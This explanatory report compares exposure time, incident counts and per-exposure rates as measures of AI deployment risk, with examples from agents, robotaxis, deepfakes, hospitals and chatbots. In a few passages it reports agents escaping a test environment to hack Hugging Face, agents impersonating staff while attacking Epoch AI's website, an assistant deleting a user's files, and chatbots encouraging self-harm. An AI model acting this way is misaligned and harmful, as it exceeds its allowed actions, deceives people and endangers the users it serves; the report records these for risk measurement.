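# Exposure time and incident counts as measures of AI deployment risk

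## What an AI risk dashboard can measure

An AI risk dashboard is a regularly updated page of figures about the harm that AI systems have caused or could cause. Companies keep dashboards for their own security and compliance staff, while research groups and a few AI developers publish theirs for policymakers and the public. Most dashboards count incidents or the AI systems in use. A less common idea is to track exposure time, which is how long a dangerous capability or permission stays active, summed over every system that has it.

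Microsoft's product is a typical company dashboard. Lowe (2026) says in *Security Dashboard for AI* that it is for chief information security officers and the people in charge of AI risk. The dashboard opens on a risk scorecard and includes an inventory of the agents, models and applications a company runs, including products from Google and OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or paying a bill, as well as producing text.

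Other company dashboards centre on incidents. RecordPoint's *Incident Dashboard* shows how many incidents are open, how severe they are, and how long staff take to acknowledge, contain and resolve them. These times cover only the response to an incident, so if an agent holds a payment permission for a year before anything goes wrong, they do not include that year.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents by type of risk and severity. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a chart called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which so far lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' clear intentions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crashes per million miles. Some "risk" dashboards report test results instead. The Center for AI Safety, for example, ranks models by their behaviour on six tests, as its *AI Safety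 Newsletter #66* explains. Test scores are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show how many copies are running, with what permissions, or for how long.

### Hazards, incidents and exposure

In this report, a hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as an agent's permission to make payments or a model's tendency to give dangerous medical advice. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments use, defines the terms differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to cases of actual harm. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. The difference between conditions and events matters for measurement because a dashboard can count events and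 track how long conditions last.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The unit of exposure depends on the hazard. For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues count conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They exclude all other chatbot conversations because this harm has no opportunity to occur in them.

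When nobody records the opportunities for an incident, analysts use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses data from California's motor vehicle department on the miles that self-driving cars cover. It has no such record for deepfakes, so it estimates the number of tools in circulation from the number of GitHub stars on the main open-source projects. Miles driven are a much closer proxy for opportunities to crash than GitHub stars are for opportunities to make a deepfake.

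Exposure time is exposure measured in units of time. For agents, the natural unit is the agent-hour, which is one agent holding a given capability or permission for one hour. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, whatever unit exposure is measured in.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A company lets AI agents pay invoices. In April, 100 agents have permission to make payments around the clock. By June, 400 agents have it, but each for only three hours a day. The agents make three wrong payments in each of the two months.

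| Measure | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 3 |
| Agents in use | 100 | 400 |
| Exposure time (agent-hours) | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 agent-hours | 4.2 | 8.3 |

The number of agents has quadrupled. The incident count is flat while exposure time has halved, so the number of incidents per unit of exposure time has doubled. A manager could use these figures, all of them correct, to report that nothing had changed, that the risk had grown, or that the company had reduced it.

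### Person-time

Epidemiologists have long added up the time they observe each person in a study, and they call the total person-time. Following 100 people for one year gives 100 person-years, as does following 10 people for ten years. Dividing the number of new cases by person-time gives the incidence rate, which is epidemiology's equivalent of an incident rate.

In *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, Rothman (2002) counts only a person's time at risk toward an incidence rate, meaning time during which the event could have happened and the researchers would have recorded it. Someone who moves away and drops out of the study stops adding to the total, as does someone who has already had a disease that a person can get only once. Rothman also warns against reading an incidence rate as a probability, because it can exceed 1 and its numerical value changes when the unit changes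 from years to months.

The method assumes that all units of time are equivalent. Martin's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* gives an extreme example in which two deaths among two people over 50 years produce the same rate as two deaths among 100 people in one year. Few readers would treat those as the same finding, and Martin cautions that rates over long periods may mean less.

*Incidence of Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma and Breast-Implant-Associated Lymphoma*, a study of a rare lymphoma linked to breast implants, uses "implant years" as its denominator, which is closer to what exposure time means for AI. In its worked example, researchers observe 100,000 women for ten years, and 4% of them have implants. That makes 100,000 × 0.04 × 10 = 40,000 implant years, so two cases would mean a rate of 50 per million implant years. The women without implants add nothing to the denominator because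 they do not have the hazard. Likewise, the 400 agents in the invoice example run for 288,000 hours in June, but only the 36,000 hours with the payment permission count as exposure.

Exposure time can be estimated from incomplete records. When exact times are missing, the University of Washington's *Introduction to Epidemiology in Global Health* recommends multiplying the average number of people at risk by the length of the period. A company could estimate agent-hours the same way by counting every night how many agents hold a permission, though it would miss any permission granted and removed between two counts.

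### From exposure to expected incidents

The hazard rate links exposure to incidents. It is the chance of an incident per unit of exposure, given that none has happened yet. *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (Aalen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010) defines it as the probability that those who have reached time *t* without the event will have it in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval as it shrinks towards zero. Engineers use the same idea. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change at the next.

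Strictly, the hazard rate covers only first failures. For machines that fail, return to service and fail again, the handbook uses a "rate of occurrence of failures" instead. Agents often keep running after a failure too, so an agent that makes one wrong payment can make another. In that case, *h(t)* below stands for the rate of repeat events, and the agent stays in the count after an incident for as long as it keeps the permission.

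With *N(t)* for the number of systems exposed during hour *t*, and *h(t)* for the hazard rate in that hour,

expected incidents = Σ *N(t)* × *h(t)*

where the sum runs over all the hours in the period. Aalen and colleagues give the continuous form: the rate of new events at any moment is the number at risk multiplied by the hazard rate, and integrating that rate over the period gives the events to expect. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, it comes outside the sum. What remains inside is the number of exposed systems added up hour by hour, which is exposure time. So

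expected incidents = *h* × exposure time

In April the company saw three incidents in 72,000 agent-hours, or one per 24,000. Suppose that in September 20 agents hold the permission around the clock for the first ten days, and 60 agents do for the next twenty. That is 4,800 plus 28,800, or 33,600 agent-hours. If April's rate still holds, the company should expect 1.4 wrong payments. If the hazard rate changes during the month, the company also needs to know when those agent-hours occurred.

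The expected number of incidents differs from the probability of having at least one. In *Thinking About Risk*, Kaplan-Moss describes an unpatched software flaw that has a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked each day. Over a year, the daily chances add up to an expected 0.365 successful attacks, but the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. For a constant hazard rate *h*, the NIST handbook's general formula reduces to 1 − e^(−*h* × exposure time), which gives practically the same answer. The expected number and the probability are nearly equal when both are small. Over 51 days, for example, the expected number is 0.051 and the probability is about 5%.

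### Two uses of the same number

A dashboard can use exposure as the denominator of a rate or show it as a separate figure, and it is easy to switch between these uses without noticing.

Waymo measures exposure in miles and advises readers to look at crashes per mile instead of total crashes, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if each car drives more safely. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), from the AI insurer AIUC, compares incidents in a public database with what businesses spend on access to AI models. Incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their starting value. Spending is only a rough proxy for exposure.

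An incident rate doesn't show how much exposure it was calculated from. A rate of 0.67 looks the same after one million miles as after 271.3 million, the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. This is why Waymo also reports the miles. Its rate of serious-injury crashes is zero in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but its cars had covered 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles and only 8.6 million in Atlanta. At the human benchmark rates for those cities, we would expect about ten serious-injury crashes over the Los Angeles miles and about two over the Atlanta miles, so the Los Angeles zero deserves more confidence.

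Exposure time can also guide a decision before any incident has occurred, which is why Kaplan-Moss treats it as a separate factor in risk, alongside likelihood and impact. If the estimated chance of a break-in through a flaw is 0.1% a day and a business will accept a 5% chance overall, its engineers have 51 days to patch the flaw. That deadline depends on the daily estimate. Exposure time alone is not a forecast, because 36,000 agent-hours could involve a great deal of danger or almost none.

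Confusing the two uses of exposure time can make bad news look good. If exposure doubles while incidents hold steady, the incident rate halves, but there are twice as many hours in which something could go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this confusion by plotting exposure and harm per unit of exposure on separate axes. They label a falling rate with growing exposure "mitigating" but still recommend close monitoring, because a failure of the existing safeguards would affect more people than before.

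### Severity

Exposure time does not measure how bad an incident would be. An hour in which an agent may refund up to $50 and an hour in which it may wire $5 million both count as one agent-hour. Incident counts do not measure severity either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, gives one record to each event or attack campaign, however many victims it had.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period: take each possible outcome, multiply its probability by the harm it would do, and add up the results. Applied to the simple case above, this puts one more factor into the formula:

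expected harm = exposure time × hazard rate × average harm per incident

A company could halve its agent-hours and still run more risk than before if the remaining permissions are the ones that allow the most damage.

Severity is fairly easy to record after an incident. The MIT tracker grades harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Waymo publishes a separate rate for each kind of outcome, such as 0.67 crashes per million miles with any injury and 0.01 with a serious injury or a death. Before an incident there is no harm to grade, so a dashboard could instead use the most harm a permission allows, measured for example by its payment limit. It could then show agent-hours separately for small, large and unlimited payments, since a single total would be hard to interpret.

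### Where the positions part

People who favour counts, rates or exposure time can all accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which terms anyone can measure in practice and which a company can usefully act on.

Exposure time is a more reliable measure of risk when the hazard rate is steady enough that twice the hours means roughly twice the incidents. Otherwise, exposure time could rise while the danger falls. The hour may also be the wrong unit for software that can sit idle all night and then take a thousand actions in a minute. In the invoice example, if the agents made as many payments in June as in April, the rate per payment did not change, although the rate per agent-hour doubled.

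It is also unclear how much reassurance a month with no incidents should give, and whether anyone can observe when a hazard begins and ends. A log may record when someone grants a permission, but a model may have been prone to giving dangerous advice for months before anybody noticed. Even with perfect records, whether shortening exposure prevents harm remains an empirical question, because the agents might make the same mistakes in fewer hours.

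## The case for counting incidents and agents

To use exposure time, a company has to know how many agents held a permission and for how long, and usually nobody outside the company knows this. An incident count doesn't require that information. Someone reports that an AI system caused harm, and an editor checks the report and adds it to the count.

Incident records also contain causes and context, which a rate leaves out. In November 2026, for example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed the case of a law professor who gave Anthropic's Claude a routine editing task and lost a year's worth of lecture notes. The professor later got the files back. A reader of that one record can see that an assistant with an editing job was able to delete files, and that measures such as a backup or narrower file access would limit the damage next time.

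*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers. A single good report may be enough to prevent a repeat or reveal a new kind of harm. An insurer also needs the rate of harm per customer or per agent, which is harder to get from a count.

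### How the main collections work

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and human editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on its front page was 1828. RockCyber's *AI incident and benchmark trends*, which takes its figures from the annual AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

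*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry does not prove that the AI was at fault. Near harms count too, so the database has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

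The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models discard unrelated stories, sort the rest into incidents and hazards, and group stories about the same event. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story may be counted more than once.

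The OECD's monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, according to OECD figures. The November count is roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total, but the two numbers measure different things. The OECD's hazards include an official's forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

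*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes how the initiative's tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The team has run a pilot comparing eight models with two expert reviewers. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so errors and gaps in the database carry over to it.

Supporters of counting can fairly call these totals a lower bound if the totals exclude near misses, forecasts and false allegations. In *AI Incidents*, the OECD expects media and academic reports to cover only a small subset of incidents. In Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that all the world's reporting captures "a fraction" of what people experience.

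The bound applies to events, though, not to victims or losses. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a woman in Ontario who reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam. Another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that editors file a new case as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the same system causes a similar harm for the same reason. This saves the editors work, but a fault can then harm many more people without raising the incident count.

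### What the law requires companies to report

News-based collections depend on what journalists notice. Reporting laws place the duty on companies, which can see more of what their systems do.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or migration control, to report serious incidents. These are incidents that harm people, infringe their rights, damage property or the environment, or disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aims as early warning of harmful patterns for authorities and clear accountability for providers. According to AI CERTs, a certification vendor, companies have two days to report the most urgent cases, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious outcomes.

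The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Few Article 73 reports are likely before then.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The threshold for reporting is high. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, three of the four types of critical safety incident require an injury or death to have already happened.

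A major break-in soon fell below that threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the law did not require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

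New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the text on the New York State Senate website, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

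None of those items measures use, and the state will not learn how many copies of the model were running or how long the fault had existed unless the developer volunteers that information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to report to the legislature every year from January 2027 on the incidents it has reviewed, which will give California an official count. Because the threshold is so high, that count could easily be close to zero every year, which would be too few incidents to show a trend.

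### Counting agents and tools

An operator with no incidents to count can still count its agents. It first needs a list of agents and their permissions, because without one nobody can calculate agent-hours or quickly switch off the right agents when a tool turns out to be faulty.

Researchers have attempted a similar inventory of the whole market. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Developers had designed half of the downloaded agents for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. The paper cites a study of 177,000 agent tools by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, as evidence that many of these agents support finance and business operations.

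Figures like these can reveal a hazard before it harms anyone. If agents that could only read documents gain the ability to send payments, more can go wrong, even if the incident count has not changed. An inventory can also cover systems that the reporting laws miss. The RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, whereas Matias and Zhang want regulators to consider autonomy, tool use and the setting in which an agent works. They also point out that a developer who releases an open model, which anyone can download and run, has little chance of seeing what goes wrong with it.

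Downloads are a weak guide to use. Someone may download an agent and never start it, and a company may download it once and run a thousand copies. User numbers have a similar weakness. Meta's agent system, Muse, reached over four million users within weeks of its launch in September 2026, but that figure does not show what each user allowed it to do.

A company's own inventory is more reliable than download figures, but the number of agents it lists depends on how engineers divide up the work. If they replace ten single-purpose agents with one that has all ten permissions, the number of agents falls by 90%, even though the permissions are the same and a single fault can now affect all of them. Listing permissions as well as agents would avoid this problem, but would not show how long each agent holds them.

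### What an incident count mixes together

The main objection to incident counts is that they combine how often AI causes harm, how much people use it and how readily they report what happens. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* argues that this makes it impossible to read risk directly from a count. As a formula,

reported incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents reported

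The number of AI incidents in the database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. This could mean that AI became 55% more dangerous per use, that people used it 55% more, or that the share of incidents reaching the database grew by 55%, for example from 10% to 15.5%.

The AI Incident Database's editors warn against reading trends into its entries. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local coverage. The cluster reflects that search rather than a sudden rise in AI harm in Kosovo. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023, so incidents can enter the database years after they happen.

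Dividing incidents by the total amount of AI news is one way to allow for growing media attention. Using the OECD's data, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that reported incidents were rising while their share of AI-related events was stable. The OECD now reports on its website that the share has fallen. The share is useful for judging whether the press has become more preoccupied with AI harm, but a wave of stories about AI company profits would lower it even if AI were no safer.

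The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen. These changes could reflect better AI systems, but they could also occur without any improvement, because thousands of new deepfakes would shrink the share of every other kind of incident.

### A test on self-driving cars

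California offers a rare chance to check a news-based incident count against better data, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* takes 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, and compares the monthly counts with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onwards.

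The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. News takes time to appear, so the researchers also tried shifting the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, with the database two months behind, was only 0.199 and not statistically significant, so slow reporting was not the main problem.

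The researchers then gave each month one of six labels, according to how high the incident level was and whether it was rising. The labels run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and the idea is that each calls for a different response from government. The two sources gave the same label in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

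(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is complete agreement.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incidents at all and the state had at least one collision, so the labels could not match. In the other 39 months, about 13 labels agreed, which is still poor. (January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months, so either the dates or the total of 85 must be wrong.)

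An algorithm that detects abrupt shifts in a series did little better. It found five shifts in the state's reports and three in the database's, with only two in common. The shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 did not appear in the database. The researchers think they reflect pandemic changes to testing and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

These results undermine counts based on news, but are less damaging to counting in general. The state's collision figures are also counts, and nobody divided them by mileage for these comparisons. The important difference is that companies have to file them. The low correlation is therefore at least as good an argument for mandatory reporting as for measuring exposure. Part of the mismatch may also arise because the database includes Teslas under human supervision and crashes outside California.

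The case for exposure data rests on a separate calculation covering December 2020 to November 2024, when mileage figures were available. The raw number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. The researchers attribute the incidents to growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the figures don't establish that the cars became safer. Even if the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time.

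Dividing by miles also does not correct for changes in reporting. If newspapers cover fewer minor robotaxi crashes, the number of news-reported incidents per mile will fall even if the cars crash as often as before.

### Deepfakes and a weak measure of exposure

Nobody has to report deepfakes, and nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, but demand for statements about the trend is strong. In early 2026, a blog post by Atherton described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline that attributed the finding to a "study", according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

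The researchers tried to improve on this with 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured exposure by GitHub stars on eight projects, halving the weight of each star every two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention, and treated whatever these two measures could not explain in the incident count as a signal of excess risk. That signal jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its long-run average for the next 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

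The jump remained when the researchers discounted stars faster as they aged and varied other settings. Those checks don't address the fact that a star is a kind of bookmark, not a record of use. Star counts miss a fraudster who makes a thousand fake videos with a commercial app, and they can include several stars from a curious programmer who never makes one. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

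They also used judgement in choosing the label. Their six-phase rules would have made the period after March 2022 "endemic and mitigated", but they called it "endemic and unmitigated" because they saw no evidence that any outside intervention had reduced deepfake risk at a structural level. For a hazard like this, a rate with a poor denominator may be no more trustworthy than a count, and its flaws are harder for a reader to see. Exposure is also difficult to estimate for chatbots, although their developers at least have records of the conversations.

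### Reading the reports instead of counting them

People can learn more from incident reports by reading them than by adding them up. In the self-driving study, the researchers tried to show this by going back to the database without the state's figures, dropping the Teslas and concentrating on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that risk rises mainly with miles driven.

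Three entries stood out as turning points. Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, marked the start of the risk in California. A crash in June 2022 showed that Cruise had begun to deploy there, and an incident in October 2023, in which a Cruise car reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian, led to the company's exit. According to the researchers, this reading identified two of the most important shifts in the mandatory reports. The match is approximate, because the nearest shifts the algorithm found in those reports were in December 2021 and August 2023.

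This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers themselves served as the experts and already knew the industry's history. No independent panel has repeated the exercise on a hazard whose course it did not know. The researchers also assumed that the risk per mile was fairly steady, so in effect they used incident reports to estimate exposure, and could find changes in the amount of driving but not in how dangerous it was.

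The better defence of incident databases is that they can be useful without measuring risk. The AI Incident Database was partly inspired by CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An engineer can use a CVE entry to fix a flaw without knowing how many computers have it. Incident 1828 could be useful in the same way. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety test by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Without knowing the rate of such incidents, any other firm that runs such tests can check whether its own agents could reach outside websites.

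Learning depends on the quality of the reports, and many lack technical detail. Booth notes that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. When a scam video circulates on Facebook, news stories name Meta but rarely the tool that made the video.

The AI Incident Database separately lists "issues", its editors' term for risks that have not yet led to a known incident. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a finding that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems. It counts as an issue because nobody was known to have exploited the weakness. An article about the dangers of deepfakes in online relationships was also an issue because it described no specific case.

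An issue is close to what this report calls a hazard, so the database also covers danger that has yet to cause harm. But each issue gets one entry, whether the weakness is in a single prototype or a million cars. By 2022 the editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but they were waiting for a known case of mistaken identity before recording an incident. Under that rule, the cameras could scan people every day for years without adding to the incident count.

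## The case for rates per unit of exposure

Supporters of rates want to divide incidents by exposure before looking for trends, because raw counts can rise with use even if AI has not become more dangerous.

Advocates of exposure rates object to arguments like the one in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI. It cites the rise from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 as evidence that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. But if people used AI more than 2.4 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, recorded incidents per use fell. Growth on that scale is plausible, since ChatGPT went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected.

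Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a denominator for incident counts the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He argues that this matters for policy because counts can rise through more failures, better reporting or wider use, and each calls for a different response. Santoro, a professor of management, also advised the project behind *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

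Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, and most employers with such software rely on it for the first round of screening. But a useful incident rate would need the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes as its denominator. Employers don't have to disclose that number, vendors don't report it, and no regulator collects it.

### Three denominators for one hospital

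Santoro's hardest case is healthcare, where hospitals already record adverse events but nobody has settled what to divide them by. He suggests three possible denominators. The first is model outputs, including every risk score or alert that an AI system generates, even if no clinician sees it. The second is AI-assisted decisions, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third is patient encounters in which any AI system was active.

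Suppose that a hospital links ten cases of harm to AI in one month. The figures below are invented.

| Denominator | Number in the month | Harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 200,000 | 0.05 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 5,000 | 2 |
| Patient encounters | 1,000 | 10 |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest, for the same ten patients. The trend can also depend on the unit of exposure. If a software update doubles the number of background risk scores, harm per output halves even though patients fare the same as before.

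Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. Roughly, a rate per output directs attention to the developer, a rate per decision to how clinicians use the advice, and a rate per encounter to the hospital. The denominators also differ in how easy they are to measure. Hospital software cannot usually trace an injury to one output among hundreds. Encounters are the easiest to count, but one in which AI did something trivial counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Decisions are a reasonable compromise, and hospitals could count them if patient records flagged AI advice, which most do not.

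The choice of numerator matters as well. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers judged that the AI had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of those recommendations. Potentially harmful advice therefore affected a patient's care in 4.6% of all encounters, and clinicians failed to stop it in 58% of the encounters where the AI gave it.

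Neither figure is a rate of injury. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the AI. A trial like this also provides a comparison with patients whose clinicians did not have the AI, which no denominator can provide.

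Most healthcare evidence has no such comparison, or even a usable denominator. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning medical devices, 16% of which described actual harm. This percentage does not give the risk of harm per use, because nobody knows how many times clinicians used the devices without filing a report.

### Miles are a good denominator, if someone reports them

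Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI that largely escapes the problem, because regulators can see both crashes and miles. This is true of California's testing programme, but less true of the United States as a whole. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes. When it first published the reports in 2022, it warned that they were not adjusted for miles or fleet size, because manufacturers held that information and did not report it. In 2026 IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, was still urging the regulator to require standardised mileage reports.

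Mengesha and colleagues therefore had to estimate the national mileage themselves. They counted 537 crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. To estimate miles, they combined an industry association's running totals with milestones that Waymo had announced, then scaled Waymo's miles up to the whole industry. Waymo's share of the industry was 49% based on one source and 68% based on another, so they averaged the results. They arrived at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, which meant the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

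The rate fell from 2024 to 2025 even without averaging Waymo's share. A share of 68% gives a 2025 rate of about 7.5, and a share of 49% gives about 4.4, both below the 2024 rate. A rough estimate of exposure is enough to show the fall because exposure grew so much faster than crashes.

Comparing rates between companies is harder than comparing them between years. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that developers choose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so a company's rate reflects both where and how well its vehicles drive. A robotaxi firm could lower its crash rate by adding easy suburban miles without improving its software. Similarly, a company could lower its payment agents' incident rate by giving them more routine invoices. Lin and colleagues want anyone who makes such a comparison to state in advance which events,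 opportunities and operating conditions it covers. They also note that the company under evaluation usually holds the best exposure records.

### Turning the idea into a procedure

Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for using rates where nobody publishes a denominator. It starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject (the people or systems of interest), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the harmful event to count, and T is the timeframe. For the invoice company, the question could be "Among AI agents that have permission to make payments, how many make a wrong payment per month?"

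Expressing risk as a rate per unit of exposure requires an analyst to commit to a denominator before looking at the numbers. It also shows when two people who seem to disagree are answering different questions, such as when one divides incidents by the number of agents allowed to make payments and the other divides by the number of payments.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines several partial sources into an estimate, as with the national mileage. In Tier 3, public figures are inadequate, so experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst assigns Tier 4 and gives no estimate. The result is no more reliable than its least reliable input, so dividing Tier 1 crash data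 by Tier 2 mileage gives a medium-confidence answer.

Next comes the comparison of trends. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising, and if it grows more slowly, harm per unit is falling. Together with the direction of exposure, this gives four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Mitigating: close monitoring |
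| Exposure falling | Concentrating: targeted protection | Receding: continue the current strategy |

A case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence cannot establish both directions.

The researchers prefer trends to absolute levels because a steady bias cancels out. If a source captures one case in ten in each of two years, its totals are far too low, but the ratio between them is right. The comparison fails if the bias changes, for example because journalists take more interest in a topic or a company redefines what it measures.

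AI risk and safety professionals want this kind of answer. Of the 44 the team surveyed, 42 said they would use the results on a dashboard if they could trust them.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main case concerns US users who turn to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The table gives the team's estimates and the number of matching entries the team found in the AI Incident Database.

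| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The database alone shows a sixfold rise. The team estimates that total harm grew by two-thirds while the danger per conversation fell by 44%, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

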